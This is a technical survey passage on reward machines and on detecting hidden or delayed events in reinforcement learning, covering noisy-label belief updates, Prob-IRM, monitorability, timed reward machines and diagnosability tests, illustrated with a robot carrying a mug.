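All these agents received the true rewards during training, although they could later act without them. Training therefore requires a way to detect the hidden events correctly, perhaps with a simulator or extra sensors. In the traffic task, a sensor at the intersection could supply the penalty during training, and the car would not need it afterward. TDM also needs training data that includes the true machine state at every step of each recorded history.

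True rewards limit how far a false belief can mislead the agent, since wandering in the foyer never earns any. But they did not prevent the failures above. The policy still takes the belief as input, and if the belief is the same for a clean kitchen and a dirty one, the policy has to learn from the reward to disregard it. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work.

### One belief for each place

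Researchers had already handled linked events in small worlds by storing what the agent knows about each place. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, keep a separate probability q for every combination of state and event, such as "there is coffee in this cell". Let α be the probability that the sensor reports the event when it is true, and β the probability that it does so when the event is false. A positive report changes q to

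qα / (qα + (1 − q)β).

Each positive report multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by α/β, and each negative report multiplies them by (1 − α)/(1 − β), so the final odds do not depend on the order of the reports.

For a mining cell with q = 0.3, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, one positive report raises the probability to 0.63, and a negative report afterwards returns it to 0.30. Digging again without a new report does not change the probability. The method avoids IBU's error because all visits to a cell share one stored probability.

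The update does not account for correlated sensor errors because it treats every report as independent evidence. A camera that misreads the same cell in the same way each time will therefore drive q towards the wrong answer.

The agent of Verginis and colleagues must also learn the reward machine. It treats an event as true wherever q is at least 0.5 and uses the resulting labels to run its current guess at the machine. When an episode's rewards do not match that guess, it searches for a new machine. If the stored probabilities have changed enough since the labels were last set, it discards the machine, the policy and the recorded counterexamples, and starts again with new labels.

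Verginis and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if the estimated labels become correct after finitely many episodes and each episode has at least 2^(|S|+1) × (|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| and |U| are the numbers of world states and machine states. With ten cells and a four-state machine, this minimum is 10,239 steps. For their 108-cell office grid, it is more than 10³³ steps. Episodes in that experiment lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence there, although the method did learn the task.

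In 75 house floor plans, the agent had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. With updated probabilities, the median run needed between 40,100 and 48,900 training steps, depending on the sensor model. With random probabilities that never changed, it needed 189,900, excluding 12 floor plans where the search for a machine took too long. In the office grid, the method worked even with a sensor that was always wrong, because the agent knew that α was 0 and β was 1. The agent needs to know the error rates, and α must differ from β.

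Storing a probability for each state works only if the agent can recognise a state when it returns to it. Li and colleagues point out that this does not scale to worlds with infinitely many states, where the links may be between similar states rather than identical ones. The method also assumes that whether an event is true in a given state never changes, and finding machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long.

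### Prob-IRM: learning the machine from noisy labels

In October 2026, Parac and colleagues published the fullest version of Prob-IRM, a method for learning a reward machine from noisy labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) tested an earlier version only in the office grid world. That version stored its action values in a table, so it had to round the beliefs. The new version uses PPO, so it can take exact beliefs as input and work in continuous worlds.

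The method starts by converting each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose two of the 108 cells in the office grid have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Even a very accurate sensor leaves considerable doubt about whether a rare event has occurred. Prob-IRM multiplies the probabilities of the separate events to get a probability for each label, then updates its belief over machine states with the IBU formula.

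To learn the machine, Prob-IRM turns each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by sampling each event according to its probability. It labels each sampled trace as a success, a failure or an unfinished episode. A logic-learning program called ILASP then searches for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for every trace it classifies wrongly. Traces that are sampled more often carry a higher penalty, so ILASP can treat rare ones as noise. Prob-IRM also adds traces generated from the current machine, because an agent that has become good at the task stops producing varied examples.

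A single contradictory episode is enough to reject a machine only when there is no noise, so Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the known outcome of each episode. The error is −log of the actual outcome's probability under that belief. The program learns a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, which is equivalent to a probability of about 0.55 in every episode. The new machine replaces the old one only if it has a better score.

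### What Prob-IRM assumes

Parac and colleagues state three assumptions. First, the probability of each event depends only on its own sensor, and the events are independent of one another given the sensor readings. Second, the agent knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. Third, the reward is 1 for success, −1 for an irreversible failure and 0 otherwise. The method also needs a list of event names and the sensors' error rates.

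Assuming that the outcome is known is a strong assumption for hidden events. In the mug task, a supervisor would have to know at the end of each episode whether the mug had ever fallen, though not when. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human could supply the outcome, which is plausible when the outcome is a clean kitchen but less so when it is a drop that left no mark.

Prob-IRM also differs from Li and colleagues' experiments in that it calculates the policy's training reward from the belief. At each step, the agent receives the increase in the probability of the success state minus the increase in the probability of the failure state. Before discounting, these rewards sum over an episode to roughly the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. A falsely high belief in success therefore raises the training reward, whereas Li and colleagues' cleaner received no reward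 for its false belief. The known outcome can correct the machine, but it does not enter this reward directly.

### Results against handmade machines and other learners

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in the office grid and three in WaterWorld, a continuous world where the agent must touch moving balls in a given order of colours. In most of the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, and it was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. They compared Prob-IRM with an agent given a correct handmade machine, a recurrent PPO agent, and ISA, an earlier method that learns machines but assumes the labels are correct.

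Prob-IRM performed almost as well as the handmade machine in nearly all these tests, although it often took longer because it first had to find a machine. The main exception was a task that required visiting four places in order, where one difficult set of maps pulled the average down at 0.8. ISA did well in the office tasks without noise and much worse with it. It failed the hardest WaterWorld task even without noise, but Parac and colleagues attribute this to their parallel training set-up, which gave it too many examples at once. The recurrent agent solved none of the office tasks, eventually solved one WaterWorld task, and made no progress on the hardest.

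In further tests with reports that were right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and very badly on five. Learning depends on some successful episodes having correct labels throughout, and such episodes become rare as tasks get longer. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all of them are right in 51% of three-place episodes but only 33% of five-place ones, before counting false alarms elsewhere.

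In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must avoid. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handmade machine reached the best possible performance, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handmade machine.

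When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handmade one. The handmade machine could jump from the start to success if coffee and the office appeared in the same label. This had a small probability at every step, which IBU added up until the program ended the episode too early. With the learned machine, belief in success grew more slowly. So a machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to use with a noisy detector.

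Keeping probabilities also removed the need to choose a cut-off. When reports were right 80% of the time, a version that accepted events with a probability above 0.7 learned the coffee task, while one that required 0.9 rejected every event and learned nothing.

### Limits of Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM repeats the error from the gold mine because it uses the IBU formula. Parac and colleagues describe an agent that receives a report assigning coffee a probability of 0.65, then receives the same report twice more while staying in the same cell. Its belief that it has collected coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new information. They report that the error had little practical effect in their experiments. But those tasks had no event like "kitchen already clean", where the agent can avoid the only place that would correct its belief. TDM would avoid the error, but it needs the true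 machine states for training, which Prob-IRM is designed to do without.

The learned machine can also leave out a necessary event. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every trace that reaches the office also contains coffee. The shortest machine that fits the data then rewards reaching the office and ignores coffee. That machine would be wrong if a new door let the agent reach the office without passing the coffee machine. False readings may help, because they break the perfect link between the two events.

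Prob-IRM lacks ISA's guarantee of reaching a correct machine after finitely many steps. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. The penalties for misclassified traces add up to 10, so ignoring the less common place adds a penalty of at most 5. A machine that accepts both places needs an extra rule with a penalty of 6, so the program always selects a machine that accepts only one. As the agent visits A and B in turn, the program can switch between the two wrong machines forever, even without noise. In the long run the switches need more and more new episodes, from two for the early ones to about 500 million for the hundredth machine, so a real training run would stop switching long before then and be left with a machine that accepts only half of the successes.

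## Events whose truth is settled later

A single drop refutes "the mug is never dropped", but the claim can't be confirmed until the episode ends, because the mug could still fall at the next step. "The lid will be shut" is confirmed at the first step with the lid down, and can be refuted only at the end of the episode. Before either claim is settled, a detector's "true" or "false" answer is a guess about the future, even if the detector has the full current state as input.

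### Three verdicts

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks a system against a specification while the system runs, use a third answer for such cases. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict on a property after a finite trace by considering every way the trace could continue:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the property;
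- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

A verdict of true or false is final, because later labels only narrow the possible continuations. The mug machine works this way for the event "the robot finishes the job without a drop". State u0 means the verdict is not yet known, the failure state u1 means false, and u2 means true.

Bauer and colleagues turn a temporal-logic formula into a monitor, an automaton that outputs one of the three verdicts after each label. They build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and mark every state from which some continuation still succeeds. The monitor runs both automata. It returns false once the formula's automaton can no longer be in a marked state, and true once the same happens to the negation's automaton. It gives each verdict at the earliest possible step, but in the worst case its size is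 doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The earliest step at which a verdict is possible depends on which continuations count. Suppose someone takes the box away for good before the mug is in it. Bauer and colleagues allow any sequence of labels, so their verdict on "the mug will be in the box" is still "not yet known". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, counts only continuations that a model of the system allows. If the box never comes back in that model, the verdict is immediately false. The tracking method of Brindise and colleagues can be slower than either. While a statement A is undecided, the method also leaves "A and not A" undecided, although no continuation could satisfy it. They accept this because they aim to follow an agent's progress, not to verify a system.

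### Monitorable properties

Some properties may never receive a final verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no finite continuation of it produces such a verdict, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly traces. They treat each trace as the start of an infinite run, so the end of an episode never determines the verdict.

| Property | Can become true | Can become false | Monitorable? |
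|---|---|---|---|
| the mug is never dropped | no | yes, at the first drop | yes |
| the lid is shut at some step | yes, when it first shuts | no | yes |
| the mug goes into the box, with no drop before that | yes, when it goes in | yes, at an earlier drop | yes |
| the mug goes into the box at some step, or the lid stays up forever | yes, when the mug goes in | no | yes |
| the lid shuts again and again without end | no | no | no |

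"The mug is never dropped" is a safety property, which means that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The lid is shut at some step" is a co-safety property, which means that every success can be detected after finitely many steps. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others, including the fourth property. A run violates it if the lid shuts and the mug never goes into the box, and satisfies it if the lid stays up forever and the box stays empty, but no finite part of either run proves the outcome. The property is still monitorable because the mug could always go into the box at the next step, which would settle the outcome.

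The definition goes back to Pnueli and Zaks, who called a property monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation of that trace settles whether the property is true. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that this leaves two ways to define a monitorable property. Bauer and colleagues require the condition to hold after every trace, whereas Pnueli and Zaks seem to have meant that it must hold after at least one. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls the weaker version weak monitorability. For example, the property "the mug goes into the box before any drop, or the lid shuts again and again without end" meets only the weaker version. Putting the mug in the box first makes it true, but if a drop comes first, no finite continuation can settle it.

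Episodes in reinforcement learning usually end. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* notes that every property of finite traces is monitorable if the monitor can observe the end. A reward machine that gives reward for "never dropped" at the end of an episode therefore needs a label that marks the end. The mug machine does not need this label because shutting the lid over the mug ends the job.

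Some monitors also give provisional verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", for whether the property would hold if the trace stopped now. Every property then has a verdict at every step, but a provisional verdict may change. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) attaches a reward to each verdict and moves to a terminal success state on either "true" or "currently true". This works for "the lid is shut at some step", but with "never dropped" alone, the task would count as a success at the first step without a drop.

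### Faults that show later

The robot cracks the mug at step 10, but water doesn't leak out until a person fills the mug at step 200. Bollig treats this kind of delay as a diagnosis problem. A fault is diagnosable if, whenever it happens, the observer can eventually rule out every possible run in which it did not happen.

Three of Bollig's examples apply to the mug. If every crack produces a leak exactly two steps later and nothing else causes a leak, the crack is diagnosable with a delay of two steps. If cracked and sound mugs look the same forever, the crack is not diagnosable. If every cracked mug eventually leaks but the wait can be any finite length, the crack is diagnosable with no limit on the delay. In that case, an episode of fixed length, however long, will miss some cracks.

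Diagnosability is a stronger requirement than monitorability here. Suppose the person may fill the mug but doesn't have to. "The mug cracks at some step" is monitorable, because a leak could still confirm it after any trace, but the crack is not diagnosable, because in some runs nobody ever fills the cracked mug. A designer who wants to penalise every crack therefore needs more than monitorability.

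### When to charge for a crack

Suppose the robot should receive a penalty of 1 for cracking a mug, and γ is 0.99. The penalty can be applied when the mug falls or when the crack shows. A third option is to apply a provisional penalty of 1 whenever the mug falls and reverse it if the mug later holds water. In the table, the mug falls at step 10 and is tested with water at step 200.

| When the robot pays | If the mug cracked | If it did not crack | What the machine stores | If the episode stops at step 100 |
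|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the cause | −1 at step 10 | 0 | nothing | the penalty stands |
| when the crack shows | −1 at step 200 | 0 | nothing, or whether the robot dropped the mug if other people can crack it too | the crack costs nothing |
| provisionally, at the fall | −1 at step 10 | −1 at step 10, refund at step 200 | that a refund may be due, and for how long | the charge stands even for a sound mug |

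Applying the penalty at the cause is best for learning, but it requires a way to detect the crack at step 10, such as a function that reads the simulator. On a real robot, the designer may know only how often falls crack mugs. If 40% do, the reward machine can give a penalty of 0.4 for every fall. The expected penalty is correct and a cut-off does not affect it, but the robot gains nothing by making its falls gentler. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a coffee machine makes bad coffee 10% of the time, lowering the reward from 1 to 0.1. Its reward machine represents the fault as a random outcome. A fixed reward of 0.91 per cup would have the same expected value, as long as the agent could not recognise bad coffee and fetch another cup.

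Penalizing the robot when the crack shows requires only a leak detector, but discounting shrinks the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 200 is worth 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 0.15, at step 10. If rushing saves the robot effort worth 0.1 and cracks the mug with probability 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.3 when applied at the cause and about 0.04 when applied at the leak, so the robot learns to be careful in the first case and to rush in the second. The learner also has to connect the leak with a drop 190 steps earlier, which is a longer version of the problem with the red-light penalty that arrives only when the car gets home. A machine state for "mug dropped" helps with this even where the reward does not require it. The machine must also keep the episode going after the lid shuts so that the mug can be tested with water.

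The provisional charge also has a problem with discounting. A refund of 1 at step 200 is worth only 0.15 at step 10, so a robot with a sound mug still loses 0.85. A full refund would have to be 1/0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 6.75. No other reward schedule avoids this, because the machine must give the same rewards for cracked and sound mugs until the test. To make a difference of 1 at the time of the fall, the rewards at the test, k steps later, must differ by γ⁻ᵏ. A reward machine that outputs numbers has only finitely many of them, so it can do this exactly only if the delay has an upper limit and the machine counts the steps.

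### If the episode stops first

If an episode is cut off before the mug is tested, the two delayed schemes make opposite errors. A penalty at the leak misses every undiscovered crack, while a provisional penalty stands for every untested fall, even if the mug is sound. The designer has to decide which error is worse. The robot also benefits from a test after the cut-off if the penalty comes at the leak, and from an early test if the penalty is provisional and the mug is sound.

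A reward for success may also depend on what happens later in the episode. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the marketplace, so it gets nothing for mining if the episode ends on the way there. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) first assigns a reward of −∞ to any run that does not reach a final state of its task monitor. Because this reward does not distinguish runs that nearly succeed from runs that make little progress, the method then adds partial credit for completed subtasks.

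The time limit is often a convenience for training rather than part of the task. In that case, the learner can add its estimate of the reward still to come instead of counting it as zero. For the mug, this works only if the agent's input shows that the mug has fallen and some training episodes run long enough to include a leak. If every episode stops at step 100, the estimated reward lost to a crack stays at zero.

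### Reward machines with clocks

To count 190 steps, an ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each count. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks instead. Each transition of its timed reward machine has a label, a guard that compares clocks with whole numbers, a set of clocks to reset to zero and a next state. For the mug, a clock x could restart at each fall. A leak while x ≤ 200 would bring a penalty of 1. Once x exceeded 200, the mug would count as sound, so the question of a leak would be settled by step 201 after the fall.

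The agent's policy has to depend on the clock values, so Roy and colleagues apply Q-learning to triples of world state, machine state and clock values. If M is the largest number in any guard, the machine treats all clock values above M the same, so a clock that counts in whole steps has only M + 2 distinct values (0 through M, and anything above M). When every action takes one step, the machine with the mug's clock is therefore equivalent to an ordinary one with up to 202 times as many states.

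In their system, the agent can also choose to wait before acting. If time is continuous, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent must wait longer than zero but loses reward the longer it waits, so its return can approach 11.3 without ever reaching it. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies within a small margin of the best, using an approximation that considers waits close to whole numbers. The number of combinations grows quickly, but most never occur. In a taxi task with 500 world states and a five-state machine, the learner encountered 2,990 of about 23 million combinations.

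Agents using timed machines earned more reward in these tests than agents using ordinary ones, but the latter could not choose to wait, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a clock. Another experiment is more relevant to the timing of rewards. A taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15 and reach the destination within 15 more. The agent did not reliably learn the task when it received a reward of 1 only at the end, but it learned to complete the whole task when it was rewarded for meeting each timing condition along the way. Whether each condition has been met is settled before the outcome of the whole task, so these early rewards never need to be reversed.

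### Learning the delay

The schemes above assume that the designer knows which causes have delayed effects and how long those effects take to appear. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns this from a robot's experience. It plans towards goals and does not use a reward machine, but its models describe the kind of process that causes such delays.

A process has a condition that starts it, a condition that must hold throughout, an effect, a strength that sets how likely the effect is, and a probability distribution over the delay. To boil water, for example, the jug must be on a lit burner and stay there. The robot's actions are processes, and so are changes in the world that continue without it. While a process runs, the robot can do something else or wait until a fact changes. The planner jumps from one such change to the next instead of simulating every step.

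The robot starts with its own skills, some basic facts it can detect and one or two demonstrations. A language model generates further facts, written as short Python functions that can query a vision-language model. The program splits the recorded episodes wherever a fact changes and groups the segments in which the same facts changed. For each group, a language model generates possible conditions, and the program keeps the one that best balances fit to the data against simplicity.

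Delays are harder to fit because a recording does not show which earlier cause produced an effect. The program keeps a probability distribution over when each possible effect arrives, and adjusts these distributions together with the delay settings to raise a lower bound on the probability of the recorded data.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated tabletop worlds, on 50 new tasks per run with more objects and harder goals than in training. It solved nearly all the tasks with coffee, dominoes and fans, and over 80% of those with boiling water and growing plants, after at most three rounds of practice. A hierarchical reinforcement learning method did much worse despite having 1,000 times as many interactions. Knowing the delays mattered. A planner with handmade facts and processes, but the same delay for every process, solved almost nothing, and in the domino world it wrongly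 classified most tasks as impossible.

In the boiling-water tasks, the system learned that water spills when no jug is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full. A hidden crack in a mug would be harder still to account for, because the conditions of a process are facts that a function can read from the current state, and neither a camera image nor the object positions would show the crack. The system could learn that filled mugs sometimes leak, and after what delay, but not which mug will leak.

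## When an event can be recovered from observations in principle

A designer with a finite model of the world can run the determination test by computer. The program searches for two possible histories that produce the same observations, with the event occurring in only one. It needs no training data, but its answer can be wrong if the model is inaccurate. If the model of the mug task leaves out a flap at the back of the box, the program will wrongly report that the observation history determines whether the mug is in the shut box.

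### Grounding a task in states, observations or knowledge

A formula such as "eventually in cell 1" describes no task until someone decides what makes "in cell 1" true. Sakçak and colleagues call this choice the grounding of the task and compare three:

- **States:** the statement is true when the robot is in cell 1.
- **Actions and observations:** statements refer only to what the robot did and what its sensors returned.
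- **Knowledge:** statements refer to the set of states the robot could be in, given its actions and observations.

The set in the knowledge grounding starts as all possible starting states. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have led to from a state in the old set and in which the sensor could have returned that observation. An exact belief would give only these states a probability above 0.

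The same formula can mean different things in different groundings. In the ten-cell corridor where the robot has no sensors and an unknown starting cell, "eventually in cell 1" grounded in states means that the robot visits cell 1. In the knowledge grounding, Sakçak and colleagues count "in cell 1" as true whenever the robot could be there, so a single step to the left is enough. To require certainty, the designer must write "possibly in cell 1 and not possibly in any other cell". Nine steps to the left satisfy this formula, because each step rules out the rightmost remaining cell.

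A grounding can express a task only if it determines whether each run succeeds. Five combinations are possible.

| Task | States | Actions and observations | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep returning to a goal, with a sensor that detects the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| visit the leftmost cell, with no sensors and an unknown start | yes | no | no |
| receive a negative reading from a distance sensor with a random sign | no | yes | no |
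| receive a useful reading from an unreliable light sensor | no | yes | yes |
| never flip a switch whose position the robot cannot see | yes | yes | no |

Knowledge can never express a task that actions and observations cannot, because the robot computes the set of possible states from them.

The first four examples come from Sakçak and colleagues, who also claim to prove that the combination in the last row is impossible. The switch is a counterexample. It starts either up or down, and the robot can flip it or leave it alone. The states and the actions each show whether the switch ever moved, but the set of possible positions is always {up, down}. The proof combines the states of one run with the actions of another and assumes that the result can happen. For the switch, the result would be a run in which the robot flips it and it doesn't move, which is impossible.

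Sakçak and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that a task with a temporal-logic formula over states has one over actions and observations whenever the actions and observations determine success. Suppose a robot cannot see a lamp that is initially off. A button turns the lamp on and off, and a lever locks it in its current state. "The lamp is eventually locked on" is a simple formula over states. The equivalent condition on actions is that the robot pressed the button an odd number of times before first pulling the lever, and basic temporal logic cannot express whether a count is odd or even.

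In a finite world, a reward machine can be translated into one that reads only actions and observations. Each state of the new machine is the set of pairs ⟨s, u⟩, of environment state and original machine state, that are possible given the actions and observations so far. If the observation history determines every reward, all the pairs in a set give the same next reward. The new machine may need up to 2^(|S| × |U|) states.

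### Diagnosability

Control engineers have studied the same problem since the early 1990s, when Ford and the building-controls company Johnson Controls wanted to identify stuck valves and failed pumps from a few sensors. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the standard definition of diagnosability to a 1995 paper by Sampath and colleagues. In that definition, the system is a finite automaton whose moves are either observable or unobservable, and the fault is an unobservable move.

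Let P(w) be the run w with its unobservable moves erased. A fault f is **diagnosable** if there is a number n such that, for every possible run s ending in f and every continuation t of at least n moves,

every possible run w with P(w) = P(st) contains f.

The earlier definition, for faults that show later, allowed any finite delay. This one sets a single limit n on the delay for all runs, so a crack that may take any length of time to leak is not diagnosable in this sense.

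The definition also helps with "never dropped". If drops are diagnosable within n moves and the observer is unsure whether one has happened, none happened more than n moves ago. A designer could therefore reward a delivery with no drops by continuing the episode for n more moves after it.

Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, describes a related property, prognosability, as the ability to raise an alarm before every fault without any false alarms. A leak from a visibly cracked mug is prognosable if a person always fills the mug eventually, but not if the person may leave it empty forever, because any alarm before the leak could then be false.

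### The two-copy test

The 1995 method tested diagnosability by building a "diagnoser", an automaton that tracks every state the system could be in and whether the fault has occurred on the way there. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, and separately Yoo and Lafortune in 2002, found a faster test. Two runs are enough to refute diagnosability, so the program only needs to follow two copies of the system at once:

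1. Write the world as a finite automaton and mark each move as observable or unobservable. Give each state a bit that records whether the event has occurred.
2. Put both copies in a starting state. An observable move has to happen in both copies together, while an unobservable move happens in one copy and the other waits.
3. List every pair of states that the two copies can reach.
4. Search for a cycle of pairs in which the event has occurred in one copy and not in the other.
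5. If there is such a cycle, the event is not diagnosable, and the path to the cycle gives two histories that look the same forever. If there is none, the event is diagnosable.

The test also limits the delay. Without a cycle, the copies can't repeat a pair of states that differ on the event, so in a system with n states they pass through at most n² such pairs.

The diagnoser is still useful while the system runs. Yin points out that updating the set of possible states takes only polynomial time per step, even though listing every set in advance may take exponential time.

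### Two histories of the mug

The gripper sensor detects a drop during a carry. Suppose the mug can also slip while the robot lowers it into the box. Whether the mug slips or the robot lets go as planned, the action is "lower", the gripper ends up empty and the image shows the mug in the box. Six states are enough to model this.

| State | Situation | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mug held over the open box | slip (unobservable) to 1; mug arrives, to 2 |
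| 1 | mug falling | mug arrives, to 3 |
| 2 | mug in the open box, no drop | lid shuts, to 4 |
| 3 | mug in the open box after a drop | lid shuts, to 5 |
| 4 | lid shut, no drop | lid opens, to 2 |
| 5 | lid shut after a drop | lid opens, to 3 |

The two copies can reach 12 of the 36 pairs. One path through them shows the problem.

| Move | Copy without a drop | Copy with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
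| slip, in one copy only | 0 | 1 |
| mug arrives | 2 | 3 |
| lid shuts | 4 | 5 |
| lid opens | 2 | 3 |

The last pair repeats an earlier one, so the copies can repeat this cycle forever. In both histories, the observations are "mug arrives, lid shuts, lid opens, lid shuts" and so on, but only one history contains a drop.

If we add a sensor to the floor of the box that distinguishes a soft landing from a hard one, the single move "mug arrives" becomes two, a soft landing from state 0 and a hard landing from state 1. When one copy is in state 0 and the other in state 1, they no longer have an observable move in common, so the pair (2, 3) cannot be reached. This removes the cycle, and the drop can be detected as soon as the mug lands.

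Yin's survey covers sensor selection, the problem of choosing which moves to make observable, as well as sensors that switch on only when needed. For example, the floor sensor only has to work while the robot lowers the mug, provided the detector or the reward machine stores the result.

### What a failed test means

Suppose the floor sensor reports one hard landing in a million as soft. The copies can then reach (2, 3) again, and the test gives the same negative result as it did without a sensor. The result depends only on whether a confusing pair of histories is possible, not on how likely it is.

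*Selective Monitoring* (2018) considers systems with known probabilities and shows that deciding whether any monitor can reach a definite answer with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time test is unlikely. In one of its examples, a monitor recognises one kind of run with probability 1 but can never confirm the other kind, so it reaches an answer only half the time. A camera that shows a chip in a dropped mug on 90% of looks has the same limitation. If its errors are independent, repeated looks would almost surely expose a dropped mug, but no number of looks would prove that a mug was never dropped.

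A single undetectable drop is enough to fail the test, so an observer may still notice other drops. Opacity is the property that the observer can never be sure the event happened, and Yin notes that checking it is also PSPACE-complete.

### Large models and episodes that end

Models are often too large for all the pairs to be listed. In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien put the practical limit at the time at about 10,000 states, which give 100 million pairs. They instead write a logical formula that can be satisfied only if there is a confusing pair of histories of length k, and give it to a general-purpose solver. They tested this on systems of linked components with six states each, some with 40 or more components. With 40 components, the solver took about 0.01 seconds to rule out confusing pairs of length 3, and the first confusing pairs appeared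 at length 4. Finding a pair proves that the event is undetectable, but finding none up to a given length does not prove that it is detectable, so they add a second formula that can sometimes prove this.

The designer may also lack a model. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, prove that in a restricted class of worlds described by logical rules, a program can learn one from recorded actions under certain conditions, even if some facts are visible only locally. In their delivery task, the agent sees a package only when standing in the same cell. The program can still learn how packages move, and infer without being told that the agent can hold one, if it always sees the agent's position and no cell contains more than one package. Without a model, a designer has to test events on data.

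The usual two-copy test assumes that the system can't make unobservable moves forever and that every state has a next move. The first assumption is easy to meet in reinforcement learning if every step's observation counts as a move, even when the image hasn't changed. The second fails whenever an episode ends. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) solves this by adding an observable move, "Stop", that repeats forever after the end.

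The added move, "Stop", has to be observable. Suppose a drop ends the episode at once, while a clean run continues. The end of the episode then reveals the drop, and "Stop" preserves that information. If the added move were unobservable, an episode that had ended would look the same as one still waiting for its next observation, and the drop would seem undetectable. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, found this error in a 2011 paper's claim that an unobservable loop could be added without affecting the result.

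### Detection that depends on the policy

Some events are detectable under every policy, while others are detectable only under some. The observation history includes the agent's actions, so two runs with the same observation history contain the same actions. If a policy that chooses actions based on this history can produce one of the runs, it can also produce the other. An event is therefore detectable under every policy exactly when it passes the two-copy test on the full model, with all actions allowed. To test a particular policy, the designer removes the actions that policy never takes and repeats the test.

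Now suppose that a fall into the box always chips the base of the mug, and the chip is visible only if the robot tips the mug over before shutting the lid. The full model still fails the test because the robot may never tip the mug, but a policy that always tips the mug before shutting the lid passes it.

| Event | Detectable under every policy? | Detectable under some policy that does the task? |
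|---|---|---|
| mug slipped during a carry | yes, from the gripper reading | yes |
| car ran a red light | no | yes, if it crosses facing the light |
| mug slipped into the box and chipped | no | yes, if the robot tips it over to look |
| kitchen was already clean | no | yes, if the agent goes in |
| mug slipped into the box and left no mark | no | no, unless the robot lowers it in a way that prevents slips |

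The car only has to choose a suitable way of doing something it was going to do anyway, whereas the robot with the chipped mug has to take an extra action just to find out whether the event occurred. The restriction to policies that do the task is necessary because a robot that never picks up the mug never drops it, which makes every drop trivially detectable.

Sampath and colleagues observe that two controllers can both meet every design goal for a system, even though faults are detectable under only one of them. Engineers usually design the controller first and add fault detection later, so they may choose the wrong one without noticing. Their remedy, active diagnosis, starts from a set of acceptable behaviours and removes as few as possible so that every fault is detectable. It produces the controller and the diagnoser together.

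Allowing fewer behaviours usually makes an event easier to detect, because there are fewer histories to confuse, but a policy that ends the episode early can make it harder. If a cracked mug always leaks two steps after the crack, a robot that finishes one step after the crack ends the episode before the leak appears. Mixing policies can also make detection harder. If a robot always drops the mug, or never does, an observer who knows this also knows whether a drop happened. An observer who doesn't know which of the two robots is acting may be unable to tell.

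According to *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025), checking a policy takes polynomial time, but finding a suitable one, a problem called active diagnosis, is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists for it. In a system built from many parts, even the check becomes impractical because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Hu and colleagues give conditions under which separate controllers for the parts are enough.

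A robot can do some of this work before it starts the task. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) builds a diagnoser in which each state has a tag for each fault, recording whether some plan could still determine if the fault is present. In the mug task, the tag for a drop would be "yes" while the lid is up and "no" once the robot has permanently locked it.

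### Rewarding what the agent knows

If the observations do not determine an event, the designer can replace it with a statement about knowledge. Temporal epistemic logic, which combines time with knowledge, has an operator K for this. In the notation of the determination test, K e is true at step t of history ω if

eₜ(ω′) is true for every ω′ in Ω with cₜ(ω′) = cₜ(ω).

An event e is known, written K e, when e is true in every possible history that looks the same to the observer so far. If the model is right, the actual history is one of these, so any known event is also true. The observer's information always determines whether K e is true, even when it doesn't determine whether e is. For example, "mug known to be in the box" can be detected from the observation history whether or not "mug in the box" can.

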